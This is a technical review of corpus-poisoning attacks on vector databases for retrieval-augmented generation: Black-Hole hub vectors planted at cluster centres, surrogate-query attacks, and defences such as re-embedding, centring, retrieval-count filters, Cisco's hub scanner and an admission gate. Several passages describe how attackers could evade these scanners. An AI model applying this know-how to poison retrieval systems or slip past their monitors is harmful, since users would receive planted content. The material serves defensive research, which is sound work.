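
If every coordinate of a random point in 768 dimensions is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the point's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 768 squared coordinates that average 1 each, or about 768. Two such points differ in each coordinate by an amount with variance 2, so the squared distance between them is about 1,536.

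| From a typical point to | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The centre | 768 | 27.7 |
| Another random point | 1,536 | 39.2 |
| The nearest of a million other points | about 1,200 | about 35 |

A point is typically closer to the centre than to even the nearest of a million neighbours. The centre is also empty, because all the points lie in a thin shell roughly 28 from it, and the innermost of a million would typically still be about 24 away. A vector planted at the centre therefore has no others near it and becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every point in the set.

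The two-to-one ratio also holds in three dimensions, where the averages are 3 and 6. But the distances there vary so much that, among a million points, almost every point has many neighbours closer to it than the centre is.

A random query's expected squared distance to a stored point y is 768 + |y|², so a point that is only somewhat central gains less than one at the centre. *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (2015) uses a similar comparison to explain natural hubs.

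### The theorem

Hanxi Li and colleagues prove a version of this for data that vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose n vectors come from one normal distribution. Let m₁ be the total variance over all directions, m₂ the sum of the squared variances along the distribution's independent directions, and L the largest single variance. With probability at least 1 − δ, a given vector is closer to the centroid than to any other stored vector if

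2(m₁ − 2√(m₂t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(m₁ + 2√(m₂t₁) + 2Lt₁)

where t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ). The left side is a cautious low estimate of the squared distance to the nearest other vector, and the right side a cautious high estimate of the squared distance to the centroid. Without the corrections, the condition would read 2m₁ > m₁, the two-to-one ratio again.

The corrections are small when two quantities are large. The effective dimension, m₁²/m₂, is roughly the number of directions with substantial variance, and it must be large compared with ln(n/δ). The effective rank, m₁/L, falls when one direction dominates, and it must be large compared with ln(1/δ). Corpus size n enters only through its logarithm, which doubles when the corpus grows from a thousand vectors to a million.

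The paper checks the condition for a million vectors, using the variances of real 768-dimensional embeddings. The left side is 1.830 and the right side is 1.697, so the condition holds. (The stated δ is 10%, but the t values in the calculation correspond to 5%.) Those variances give an effective dimension of about 590, and the condition would still hold beyond 100 million vectors.

Measurements on real text fall well short of this. The group embedded passages from HotpotQA with three BGE models and counted how many vectors were closer to the centroid than to any other stored vector. Under Euclidean distance, the share was 99% in a database of 100 vectors but 39 to 66%, depending on the model, in one of 100,000. The theorem's assumption is the likely cause, because texts cluster by subject, and a passage's nearest neighbour in its own cluster is much closer than it would be by chance.

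Even so, 39 to 66% is high for one vector. Unseen queries behaved almost the same way as stored vectors, so a single planted vector could rank first for around half of all queries in a database of 100,000. GASLITE's text passages were far less successful on general queries for most models, though their corpus was much larger.

### What changes under cosine similarity

The theorem above concerns Euclidean distance, while most text search uses cosine similarity, which gives the centre less of an advantage. Suppose that every stored vector has length 1, that the average cosine between them is r, and that queries are spread in the same way. The plain average of the stored vectors is then shorter than 1, with length √r, and lies inside the sphere on which the others sit. Its average squared distance to a query is 1 − r. A genuine document with cosine s to the query is at squared distance 2 − 2s.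 The centre is therefore closer whenever

s < (1 + r)/2

Under cosine similarity, the centre's shorter length no longer helps, and the centre wins only if s < √r, the same limit as for GASLITE's ideal vectors. With r = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 under Euclidean distance and 0.71 under cosine similarity. With r = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.60 and 0.45.

The April experiments show the same ordering. Switching from cosine to Euclidean distance raised the planted vectors' share of the top ten places on MS MARCO from 80.5% to 97.1%. Scaling every incoming vector to length 1 takes little compute, but it removes only the extra advantage that planted vectors gain from Euclidean distance.

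### Why one centre is not enough

As a corpus grows, a global centre loses its advantage and natural hubs shift towards local centres. *Localized Centering* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2015) showed this with synthetic documents generated as sparse word counts. With 2,000 documents in 4,000 dimensions, the hubs were the documents most similar to the global centroid. With 10,000 documents in 500 dimensions, a document's retrieval count had a correlation of 0.18 with its similarity to the global centroid and 0.77 with its similarity to the average of its 20 nearest neighbours.

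On four real document collections, subtracting the global centroid reduced hubness only at sizes up to about 500 documents. The tests used word-count vectors, but with neural embeddings too, the advantageous positions for a poisoned vector in a large collection are near the centres of local clusters.

The Black-Hole Attack runs k-means on the stored vectors and plants vectors around each cluster's centre, adding a little random noise to each one and planting more in larger clusters. To be retrieved, a planted vector only has to be closer to the query than the documents near it are. With clusters of about 100 vectors each, more than 84% of vectors had a planted centre as their nearest neighbour under Euclidean distance, and more than 74% under cosine similarity, at every database size up to 100,000.

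The attack doesn't require well-separated clusters. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, averaged about 0.06 on all three corpora. A vector that falls inside a neighbouring cluster still has that cluster's centre as a near neighbour.

But this solution requires many more planted vectors. A database of 100,000 vectors with 100 in each cluster has 1,000 clusters, so planting one vector at each centre gives a poisoning rate of 1%. On average, each planted vector can be the nearest neighbour of only about 0.1% of queries.

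### What the attacker needs to know

The October version has four attack paths for attackers with different capabilities. All of them require write access to the index.

The most direct path also uses read access, because the attacker computes the cluster centres from the stored vectors. The attacker doesn't need a sample of users' questions. Database vendors such as Weaviate and Milvus recommend encrypting disks or connections, but this doesn't stop an attacker who can use the normal query interface, which returns the vectors in plain form.

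An attacker can also use surrogate queries, which stand in for the questions users will ask, instead of the stored vectors. The attacker embeds and clusters these queries, then plants vectors at the cluster centres. GASLITE's simulated ideal vectors use the same idea, but here planting the vectors is itself the attack. The attacker needs access to the exact version of the embedding model used for the corpus. When the group embedded the same queries with versions 1 and 1.5 of BGE and searched a corpus embedded with version 1.5, the two top-ten lists overlapped by only 48 to 64%. For two versions of GTE, the lists did not overlap at all.

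The surrogate-query attack was strong on 10 of 14 datasets. Where it worked, it could beat the version based on stored vectors because it targets the regions where queries fall. Questions are short and phrased differently from passages, so an embedding model may place them in a somewhat different region.

### How much of the top ten the planted vectors fill

The main measure is occupancy, the average share of a query's top ten results that are planted vectors. The table shows occupancy, in per cent, for planted vectors at the centres of the stored clusters.

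| Poisoning rate | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41.27 | 15.17 | 17.18 |
| 0.5% | 69.00 | 40.65 | 41.79 |
| 1.0% | 76.97 | 54.87 | 52.91 |
| 1.5% | 77.45 | 55.23 | 53.28 |

The highest share of queries successfully attacked, according to the paper's abstract, is 94.4%. In April, with 100,000 randomly sampled vectors from each dataset, occupancy at 1% for the Contriever model had been 93.66% on HotpotQA, 80.50% on MS MARCO and 83.15% on Natural Questions. Larger corpora probably explain at least part of the fall from these figures.

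MS MARCO has about 9 million passages, so a rate of 1% means planting about 90,000 vectors. The group also tested the attack on MS MARCO v2, which has 138 million documents, where 1% is 1.38 million vectors. The 2023 corpus poisoning attack on Contriever needed only one passage.

Occupancy also shows how rarely each planted vector is retrieved. At 1% on MS MARCO, a query returns about 5.5 of the 90,000 planted vectors, so the average planted vector is retrieved for roughly one query in 16,000. That is 55 times the rate of an average item in the corpus, which makes the planted vector a hub by most definitions, though far from a universal one.

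The April experiments give a better indication of how often a single planted vector is retrieved. They used 100 clusters, so at a poisoning rate of 0.1% the attacker planted 100 vectors, about one at each centre. Occupancy with Contriever was 19.3% on HotpotQA, 31.0% on MS MARCO and 25.2% on Natural Questions. Each vector was therefore in the top ten for 1.9 to 3.1% of queries on average, roughly 17 to 28 times as often as Pathak and Sharma's median natural hub in a corpus of the same size.

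At 1%, each of the 100 centres had about ten planted vectors, enough to fill a whole top ten, which is probably why adding more had almost no effect. Most of these vectors are needed only to push every genuine passage out of the results. An attacker who wanted one planted text in each top ten would need far fewer.

The type of search index made little difference to the attack in April, except with a graph-based index that already worked badly with GTE on MS MARCO. On three older datasets of 96 to 128 dimensions, which do not come from modern language models, occupancy was only 11 to 26%, as expected from the argument about dimensions.

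The April paper also planted text in the same databases. For each of 100 chosen questions, the researchers wrote ten advertisements with an optimised opening. This made 1,000 texts in all, the same number of items as in the vector attack at 1%. At least one advertisement reached the top ten for every chosen question, but for at most 0.2% of other questions. The comparison shows how much more freedom the vector attacker has, but it doesn't measure what a text hub could do, because the researchers aimed each text at a single question.

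### The effect on answers

The planted vectors crowd out the passages that contain the answer. In the October version, the F1 score on HotpotQA fell from 51.8 to 37.0. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. In April, the group had reported larger falls after attacking a reproduction of LongRAG, a RAG system for long documents.

| Question set | F1 before, April | F1 after, April |
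|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.7 | 24.6 |
| 2WikiMQA | 46.3 | 23.2 |
| MuSiQue | 20.9 | 3.2 |

The researchers suggest that the language model relies on what it learned in training when the retrieved passages don't help. That would explain why the scores on the first two sets only halve. If so, the damage should be worse for a company's private documents, which the model was not trained on.

### When the text does not match its vector

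The attacker writes the vector and the text separately, so the text can be a well-written advertisement, a false claim or an instruction to the model. Perplexity filters, readability ratings and the masked-word check would not detect it, because they rely on traces of optimised wording and this attack doesn't need to optimise the wording.

The attack can be detected because the stored vector does not match its text. If the operator runs each stored text through the embedding model again and overwrites the old vector, the new vector reflects the text's meaning and the hub disappears. Systems that accept only text and compute every vector themselves are not exposed to this attack.

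Re-embedding the corpus with a new model also invalidates the planted positions, but Hanxi Li and colleagues judge it too expensive to do often. For the 138 million documents of MS MARCO v2, they estimate more than ten hours on eight H200 graphics processors, or $166 with OpenAI's small embedding model and $1,079 with the large one. That looks modest for a corpus of that size. An operator could also check only new entries. At the same price per document, re-embedding the 1.38 million entries added by a 1% attack would cost under $2 with the small model.

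The operator may prefer to compare the two vectors and reject entries that differ too much. Some tolerance is necessary, because the same model gives slightly different numbers on different hardware, and more so when one side runs a compressed version. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, worked out how much a tolerance concedes to an attacker who tampers with one vector to hijack one question. They define a question's margin as the angle between the query and the nearest wrong passage, minus the angle between the query and the right one. An attacker who may turn a vector by an angle α can put a wrong passage first whenever the margin is below α:

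hijack rate = share of questions with margin < α

On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the median margin was only 5.2° for one embedding model and 7.4° for another. A check that requires a cosine of at least 0.999, which is an angle of at most about 2.6°, left 25% of questions open to hijacking for the first model and 17% for the second. A threshold of 0.904, loose enough for a small model compressed to 8-bit numbers, left 98 to 100% of questions open.

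Black-Hole vectors have to move much further than this. By the square-root rule used for GASLITE's ideal vectors, texts with an average cosine of 0.7 typically lie about 33° from their centre. Even the loose threshold would reject a planted vector attached to one of these texts. To avoid this, the attacker would have to find a text that already embeds near the centre, which GASLITE found difficult.

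Compression can undo this protection. Many databases compress vectors heavily with product quantisation, and in tests by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis the error from compression alone reached 23 to 40°. A check loose enough to accept every untampered entry could then also accept a cluster centre. They recommend that the operator recompute the compressed code from the text, compare it with the supplied code, allowing only small rounding differences, and store the recomputed version. In a database of 57,638 financial documents, this comparison caught all 60 tampered entries. The tolerance check accepted all 60, and the attacker's document ranked first for 25% of the target questions.

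*VectorSmuggle* (2026), a study of hiding stolen data inside embeddings, found that the major vector databases do not appear to have built-in controls on the integrity of embeddings. It proposes cryptographic proof of where each embedding came from. A signature reveals later tampering, but it doesn't help if the attacker signs the embedding.

### Reshaping the space

Because the attack relies on hubness, the group also tested methods for reducing it, most of them developed for classifying images from a handful of examples.

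Z-score normalisation (ZN) shifts and scales the entries of each embedding so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. *Hubs and Hyperspheres* (Trosten, Chakraborty et al., 2023) points out that this does not make the average of all the embeddings zero, so hubs can survive it. Centred L2 normalisation (CL2) does remove the average by subtracting the centroid from every embedding, and then scales each result to length 1.

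The third method, noHub, comes from Trosten and colleagues themselves. They prove that points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs, because the points have no centre of mass and no region is denser than another. Spreading real embeddings evenly would destroy their meaning, however, so noHub computes new positions z that minimise a compromise:

L = −ακ Σ pᵢⱼ (zᵢ · zⱼ) + (1 − α) ln Σ exp(κ zᵢ · zⱼ)

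The first term keeps points together if they were similar before, as measured by pᵢⱼ, and the second pushes all points apart. The parameter α sets the balance between the two terms, and κ controls how sharply similarity counts.

The April results below are for Contriever with 1% poisoning. Recall is the share of a query's original top ten results that the search still returns after the change when there is no attack.

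| Method | Occupancy, HotpotQA | Occupancy, MS MARCO | Occupancy, Natural Questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ZN | 83.1% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 86–90% |
| CL2 | 1.7% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 0.7% | 13.9% | 47.3% | 5–11% |

ZN has little effect on either the search results or the attack. With noHub, the search returns almost none of its original results, which is unsurprising for a method designed for small batches of images. CL2 is the only one of the three that an operator might consider.

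An invented example shows why CL2 works. Suppose the average cosine is 0.6 between any two texts and 0.7 between two in the same cluster. A planted cluster centre then has a cosine of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 with a query from that cluster, so it outranks a good document whose cosine is 0.82. Subtracting the centroid turns a cosine s between two ordinary texts into (s − 0.6)/0.4. The document's score becomes 0.55, but the planted centre's drops to 0.50 because much of its similarity came from the direction all the texts share.

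Recall here measures only agreement with the old results, and the experiment did not test relevance directly. Some of the passages that CL2 brings in may be as relevant as those it replaces. If that happens often, the loss of 23 to 41% overstates the harm.

### Counting retrievals, and the wrong probes

The group's other defence detects the hubs directly. It clusters the database, draws 1% of each cluster at random as probes, and finds each probe's nearest neighbours. It then counts how often each vector appears in the results, takes the median count among vectors that appear at least once, and deletes every vector whose count is more than twice that median.

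Against vectors at the centres of the stored clusters, this filter cut occupancy from 76.97% to 7.09% on HotpotQA, but only from 83.15% to 31.78% on Natural Questions. The researchers blame natural hubs, which they think are more common in the Natural Questions corpus and harder to tell apart from planted ones. In April the filter removed only about 0.1% of the vectors in a clean database, and the search still returned more than 99% of its earlier results.

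The filter failed against vectors placed at surrogate-query centres, reducing occupancy only from 93.36% to 91.90%. It uses stored documents as probes, and their nearest neighbours are mostly other documents, so a vector placed among the queries is retrieved rarely in the test but often by users' queries. The image hub had the same advantage because it lay among the captions, away from the photographs.

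The obvious fix is to draw probes from real questions, which a running system has in its logs but a new one does not. The choice of probes matters just as much for Cisco's scanner, described in the next section. Counting also requires a separate search for each probe, so using 1% of 138 million documents as probes means 1.38 million searches. The researchers consider this impractical for very large indexes.

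### Filters that use clusters

Some RAG defences cluster documents for a different reason, namely that poisoned texts written for the same question tend to resemble each other. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) clusters the whole corpus and removes documents that lie too close to a cluster centre, which is where the basic Black-Hole Attack puts its vectors. But the filter embeds each document from its text, and this re-embedding would move the planted items even without the filtering. A version that reused the stored vectors should catch items planted at the centres of corpus clusters, but probably not those at the centres of surrogate-query clusters.

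*TrustRAG* (2025) uses only the retrieved passages. It clusters the top-k, discards suspicious groups, and then has the language model weigh the rest against its own knowledge. If seven or eight of the top ten results are planted and their texts are alike, the clustering stage has a large group to detect. A single planted chunk among five results is harder to catch. In TrustRAG's own tests, when a fifth of the retrieved passages were malicious, a malicious document could survive the first stage, leaving the second to deal with it.

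The clustering stage also removes good passages. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that it often removed every retrieved text even when all were harmless. *CamoDocs* (2026) measured the effect on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events that a model can answer only from the passages. Without an attack, TrustRAG removed 91.48% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.13% to 5.79%.

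## Cisco's scanner for hub documents

The filter that the Black-Hole group tested uses only how often a set of probes retrieves each vector. Cisco's scanner combines that count with several other signals. Idan Habler and colleagues at Cisco released the scanner, originally named HubScan, as open-source software in February 2026, with a paper called *Adversarial Hubness Detector*. In their announcement on Cisco's blog, Chang, Habler and Narajala write that the research also underlies part of AI Defense, the company's commercial security product. Cisco AI Defense's *Open Source Security Tools* lists the scanner alongside scanners for AI agents and model files.

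### What one scan does

The operator points the scanner at an existing vector database. In the published tests, a scan ran as follows:

1. Choose 10,000 probe queries. Half are the embeddings of randomly chosen stored items, and half are the centres of clusters of stored items.
2. Search the database with each probe and record the top 20 results.
3. Add up how often each item appears. The scanner weights these appearances, so they do not all count equally.
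4. Convert each total into a robust z-score, which measures how far the item is from a typical one.
5. Check how widely the item's appearances spread over different topics, whether they survive small changes to the probes, and whether the item has near-copies.
6. Combine the results into one weighted score and sort the items by it.

The operator then reviews the top-ranked items, up to an alert budget set as a fixed share of the corpus. Chang and colleagues advise scanning these items for malicious content. This second scan is needed because the hub score depends on where an embedding lies, not on what the text contains.

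Because the probes come from stored items, the operator needs no log of real questions, but cluster centres are unusual queries. In the invented figures from the discussion of centring, the average cosine is 0.6 between any two texts and 0.7 between two in the same cluster. A universal hub at the centre of all the texts then has a cosine of about √0.6 = 0.77 with a typical text, which is lower than a good match at 0.82. Its cosine with the centre of a cluster is about √(0.6/0.7) = 0.93, while the cluster's own documents average only √0.7 = 0.84. Centre probes therefore make universal hubs easier to find than real texts would, but they can also raise the score of a harmless central document that users rarely see. Probes drawn from stored items can also miss vectors planted among the queries, as happened to the Black-Hole group's filter.

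### Why the score uses the median

An ordinary z-score subtracts the mean from an item's count and divides by the standard deviation. Planted hubs inflate both. Suppose ten items have these retrieval counts, the last two being planted:

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 60, 60

The mean is 14.2 and the standard deviation is 22.9, so each planted item has a z-score of (60 − 14.2) / 22.9 = 2.0. Many outlier rules use a threshold of 3 and would miss both.

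The robust version uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the counts from their own median:

z = (count − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score when the data are normally distributed. In the example, the median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so each planted item scores 57 / 1.4826 ≈ 38. Raising the two counts from 60 to 6,000 would leave the median and the MAD unchanged.

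The ordinary score fails here because the planted items are a fifth of the data. If a share p of the items is planted and all of them have the same count, their ordinary z-score can never exceed

√((1 − p) / p)

however high the count is. For p = 20%, the ceiling is 2. For ten hubs among 5,010 items, as in Cisco's main benchmarks, it is about 22, so the ordinary score would probably have found those hubs too. The robust score is more useful when an attacker plants a lot of items, up to half of the corpus, after which the median itself is a planted item's count.

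### Spread, stability and copies

A popular page on one subject can have a high count without being an attack. The scanner therefore sorts the probes into clusters and measures how evenly an item's appearances are divided among them, using normalised Shannon entropy:

H = −(1 / ln C) Σ p_c ln p_c

C is the number of clusters, and p_c is the share of the item's appearances that come from cluster c. With four clusters, an item that appears ten times in each scores 1. An item that appears 37 times in one cluster and once in each of the others scores 0.25. In the tests, universal hubs averaged 0.92 and hubs aimed at one subject averaged 0.06. The measure ignores volume, so an item that appears only once in each cluster also scores 1. The score is therefore useful only together with the count.

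The stability check takes the 200 highest-scoring candidates by default, adds random noise to the probes and counts again:

stability = average appearances with noise / appearances without noise

A value near 1 means that the item is still retrieved when the queries shift, which Habler and colleagues regard as typical of hubs. By default, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each entry of the embedding, which rotates a 512-entry query by about 13°.

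To test the stability check, the group built a second kind of hub from weighted averages of document embeddings and raised the noise to 0.15. Noise at that level is more than three times as long as the query and turns it by about 74°, so little of the original question remains. The main kind of hub lost less than 4% of its appearances, while the averaged kind lost up to 68%. The paper calls the averaged hubs brittle and concludes that the check catches them. But if high stability is the warning sign, brittle hubs look like ordinary documents. The experiment shows that the check can tell the two kinds of hub apart, but not that it can tell brittle hubs from harmless text.

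The duplicate check looks for items with identical text or nearly identical embeddings, because an attacker may plant many copies to cover more queries or to keep each copy's count low. It also lowers the scores of large groups of duplicates, which are often harmless boilerplate such as page footers. This might also lower the scores of an attacker's copies if there are enough of them.

The spread and stability checks need query embeddings, so the scanner switches them off when a system searches only by matching words. If a system reorders its results with a second model, the scanner can count appearances in the reordered list, which is what the language model receives.

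### Scanning within one subject

A hub that targets questions about mortgages may be retrieved for too few of the probes to stand out overall. In its domain-aware mode, the scanner groups the probes by subject, using the database's labels or, if it has none, k-means clusters. It then calculates a separate z-score for each subject and keeps the highest.

It also calculates a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from the item's hub rates across subjects. Equal rates in four subjects give 0. A rate of 60% in one subject and zero in the other three gives 0.75, the maximum for four subjects. A high value suggests that the item dominates a single subject.

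To test whether a scan over all subjects could miss targeted hubs, the group planted 15 universal hubs, labelled benign, and 10 hubs that each targeted one subject. The attack penalised the targeted hubs for similarity to queries on other subjects, much as Phantom does. When the operator reviewed only the top ten items, the universal hubs filled every place, so recall (the share of relevant planted hubs that the review finds) was 0%. When the group restricted the probes to the targeted subject, recall was 100%.

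The targeted hubs were already close to the top of the first list. Their AUC was 0.995, so a randomly chosen targeted hub outscored a randomly chosen other item 99.5% of the time. Among 5,000 items, that puts about 25 others ahead of the average targeted hub, so a longer review would have found most of the targeted hubs. Among a million items, the same AUC would put about 5,000 ahead.

The restricted scan also assumes that the operator knows which subject to examine. Food-101, one of the benchmark image sets, has 101 subjects, so reviewing ten items for each would mean up to 1,010 reviews in a gallery of 5,010 items. Pathak and Sharma dispute that per-subject scanning helps at all in ordinary text search (see the next section).

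### Ten hubs among 5,000 items

The main benchmarks used CLIP embeddings of two image sets, Food-101 and MS COCO, and embeddings of one text set, FiQA, from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Precision is the share of reviewed items that are planted hubs.

| Benchmark | Items | Planted hubs | Alert budget | Items reviewed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 5,010 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
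| Food-101 | 5,010 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| MS COCO | 5,008 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| MS COCO | 5,008 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| FiQA | 5,005 | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 100% | 100% |

With ten hubs and ten reviews, recall and precision are always equal, because each hub the scanner misses lowers both by ten percentage points. With 20 reviews, precision cannot exceed 50%, because there are only ten hubs to find. The text result covers only five planted items.

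The group also ran an ablation, testing the scanner with parts removed to see what each contributes. On Food-101, the z-score alone found four hubs in the top five items and eight in the top ten. Adding the spread measure raised these counts to five and ten, the most possible. The full scanner found nine in the top ten. A difference of one hub is too small to show that the extra checks do harm, but the benchmark gives no evidence that they help.

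Habler and colleagues report that the z-scores of ordinary items clustered near zero, while those of planted hubs were above 20. But on the z-score alone, two ordinary items ranked above two of the planted hubs, so some natural hubs in a gallery of 5,000 pictures are evidently as prominent as a planted one.

### When planted items are no longer rare

In a separate experiment, the group increased the planted share of the corpus from 0.1% to 30%. The table shows the AUC of the z-score alone, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two added sets are CodeSearchNet, a collection of code, and abstracts from the medical database PubMed.

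| Planted share | CodeSearchNet | PubMed | FiQA | Food-101 | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

AUC declined much faster on the three text and code corpora than on the two image sets. Habler and colleagues attribute the decline to many planted items shifting the baseline. That cannot be the cause on its own, because AUC depends only on the order of the items. Within one scan, a different median or MAD shifts and rescales every score in the same way, which leaves the order unchanged.

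Competition between the planted items is a more likely cause, because each probe returns 20 results however many hubs there are. If a quarter of the planted items took nearly all the places and the others came up as rarely as ordinary documents, the AUC would be about 0.62, the lowest value in the table. The decline would then be less worrying, because the scanner would mostly be missing hubs that searches rarely return.

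The paper considers it unlikely that planted chunks would make up 10 to 30% of a corpus, and suggests watching for sudden growth in the corpus instead. That is reasonable for a large collection, but if a corpus were the size of the medical textbook in *RAGRouter-Bench* (538 chunks), a single uploaded file of 60 chunks would make up 10% of the total.

### A thousand reviews for a million passages

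To estimate false alarms, the group scanned one million of the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages without planting any hubs. The 99th percentile score was 2.3, the 99.9th was 5.0, and no passage scored 10 or more. Planted hubs in the earlier benchmarks had scored 13 to 17. The group therefore recommends investigating any passage that scores above 10.

An alert budget of 0.1% on a million passages means 1,000 reviews per scan, or about 33 hours of work at two minutes each, and in this corpus every alert would be false. A budget of 0.2% would double the work, and scanning the full collection at 0.1% would require 8,800 reviews. If an attacker had planted ten hubs in the million passages and all ten ranked in the top 1,000, precision would be 1%. The benchmarks could reach 90% only because the group planted as many hubs as it reviewed items.

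A fixed threshold of 10 would have been far more practical, since it would have produced no alerts on the clean passages. But it is doubtful that a threshold from the small benchmarks carries over. The group planted no hubs in MS MARCO, so the audit compares clean scores from a million web passages with hub scores from collections of about 5,000 items, most of them images.

The robust z-score also behaves differently at the two collection sizes. A scan that retrieves 20 results for each of 10,000 probes produces 200,000 results in total. That averages 40 per item in a collection of 5,000 items but only 0.2 in a collection of a million passages, where at least 800,000 passages never appear. If the audit used the same number of probes, the median and the MAD were both zero, and the formula would divide by zero.

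There are ways around this, but each changes the scale. The counting filter in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* takes the median only over vectors that appear at least once. Pathak and Sharma's per-subject score never lets the denominator fall below the share that a single probe represents. With that floor, an item that 1% of 10,000 probes retrieve would score 100, far above the 13 to 17 of the benchmarks. But a larger corpus has more close matches to crowd out a hub, which would lower its score. Finding out where hubs rank would require planting them in the million passages.

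The paper reports that planted hubs score 5.8 times as high as the 99th percentile of clean data, but 10,000 clean passages score above that percentile. The highest clean score was between 5 and 10. If it was close to 10, the lowest planted hub scored only about 1.3 times as high.

### Vectors instead of texts

The planted hubs in these benchmarks were points chosen directly in the embedding space. The attack looks for the vector h of length 1 that is most similar to a set T of target queries:

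h* = argmax over |h| = 1 of Σ sim(h, q), for q in T

For the universal hubs, T contained 200 queries, and the search ran for 1,000 steps. If sim is cosine similarity, no search is needed, because the exact solution is the scaled centroid that GASLITE's simulation used. The paper attributes its method to Zhang and colleagues, but they altered actual images and audio clips, whose embeddings only approached the centroid.

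The difference matters most for text. On E5, 100 GASLITE passages captured a fifth as many general queries as 100 ideal vectors. The perfect result on FiQA therefore concerns five points that perhaps no readable or unreadable passage could occupy. A real text hub would probably come up less often, which would make it harder to detect and also less harmful. Chang and colleagues support their warning about poisoned documents with a single hub that came first for over 84% of test queries. The figure matches the result for one altered image searched with captions, not for a document. (The blog also cites incidents in Google and Microsoft products, which belong with the effects of poisoned documents on answers.)

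Pathak and Sharma independently tested the software on 100,000 text passages embedded with BGE-large. With 0.4% of the passages flagged for review, it found every planted hub, both universal and single-subject, with an AUC of 1.0. This is better evidence than the FiQA test because the corpus is 20 times larger. But the planted items were again vectors, and the test mostly used real questions as probes, which a new system may not have. Reviewers would also have to check 400 passages to find 24 universal hubs, a precision of 6% at best.

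### An attacker who knows about the scanner

The attack in Cisco's benchmarks was not designed to evade the detector. Habler and colleagues describe this as realistic, but anyone can download the scanner, run it on a similar public corpus and weaken a hub until its score looks ordinary. Such a hub would be harder to spot in a corpus like MS MARCO, where 1,000 clean passages in the million scored above 5.0. A hub that scored at their level would reach fewer users, but the benchmarks do not show how many fewer.

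An attacker can also keep each document's retrieval count low by spreading the attack over several documents. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), 40 to 60 cooperating texts among two million documents put at least one text in the top five for 72 to 74% of unseen questions on their subject. A retrieval-count rule simpler than Cisco's scanner caught none of the texts.

The probes may also miss a narrow subject, just as they may miss a rare Phantom trigger. If a subject has 100 passages in a corpus of a million, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 randomly chosen document probes include none of them. The centre probes help only if one of the clusters covers the subject.

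The paper acknowledges most of these problems. Its listed limitations are that the scanner needs probes representative of real queries, that attackers may adapt to it, that it may miss hubs with very low hub rates, and that the z-score becomes less effective once planted items exceed 10% of the corpus. Because the scanner examines items already in the database, a hub can reach users until the next scan. Habler and colleagues propose, as future work, a version that would score each document against a fixed set of queries during indexing.

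## Testing documents for hubness before they enter the index

Scoring documents as they arrive would close the gap between scans. Pathak and Sharma tested this approach in *When Global Gating Is Enough* (June 2026). Their admission gate compares each new document with a fixed set of probe queries before the database stores it, and holds back any document that would be retrieved for too many of them.

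### How the gate scores a document

The operator first runs every probe query once and stores its entry score s(q), the similarity of the k-th best match in the current corpus. A new document d would enter a probe's top-k if its similarity to the probe is higher than that. The document's score is the share of the n probes for which this happens:

h(d) = (1/n) Σ 1[E(qᵢ) · E(d) > s(qᵢ)]

The defender quarantines a document if h(d), the share of queries that would retrieve it, reaches a threshold θ. A GASLITE attacker wants to maximise this share but cannot compute it without the corpus, which the defender has.

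The main test used BGE-large, 100,000 documents, 5,571 probes and k = 10, with a threshold of 0.0007. Since 0.0007 × 5,571 = 3.9, a document goes into quarantine if it would enter the top ten for at least four probes. The table applies the rule to four documents, of which the first two are invented.

| New document | Probes it would enter | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical page | 0 | 0% | Admit |
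| Fairly popular page | 3 | 0.05% | Admit |
| Median natural hub | 6 | 0.11% | Quarantine |
| Hub that reaches 20% of queries | 1,114 | 20% | Quarantine |

A document that appears in the top ten for four of the 5,571 probes appears about seven times as often as the average document. The probes' top tens have 55,710 places in total, which is 0.56 for each of the 100,000 documents.

The rule limits how widely a document that passes the gate can be retrieved. If the probes are a fair sample of users' questions, a document with a true hub rate of 0.05% has about a 70% chance of appearing in the results for three probes or fewer and passing. At 0.1% the chance is about 19%, and at 0.2% it is below 1%. The limit is less reliable when the sample is poor. When Pathak and Sharma ranked documents by gate score and by retrieval count over all the queries, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77,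 which rose to 0.92 with 8,000 probes.

### Planted vectors and planted text

For most tests, Pathak and Sharma planted vector hubs, as Cisco had done, and kept the attacker's queries separate from the defender's. The gate caught every universal hub in both the main corpus and a second corpus of general web text.

Hubs that target one subject are harder to catch, because the attacker can make them match fewer queries so that they look less suspicious. The researchers built these hubs with a penalty, λ, for matching queries on other subjects. The table shows the results, in per cent, as λ increases.

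| Penalty λ | Queries reached, all subjects | Queries reached, target subject | Hubs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.1 | 93 | 100 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 59 | 100 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 25 | 92.5 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 7 | 35.5 |
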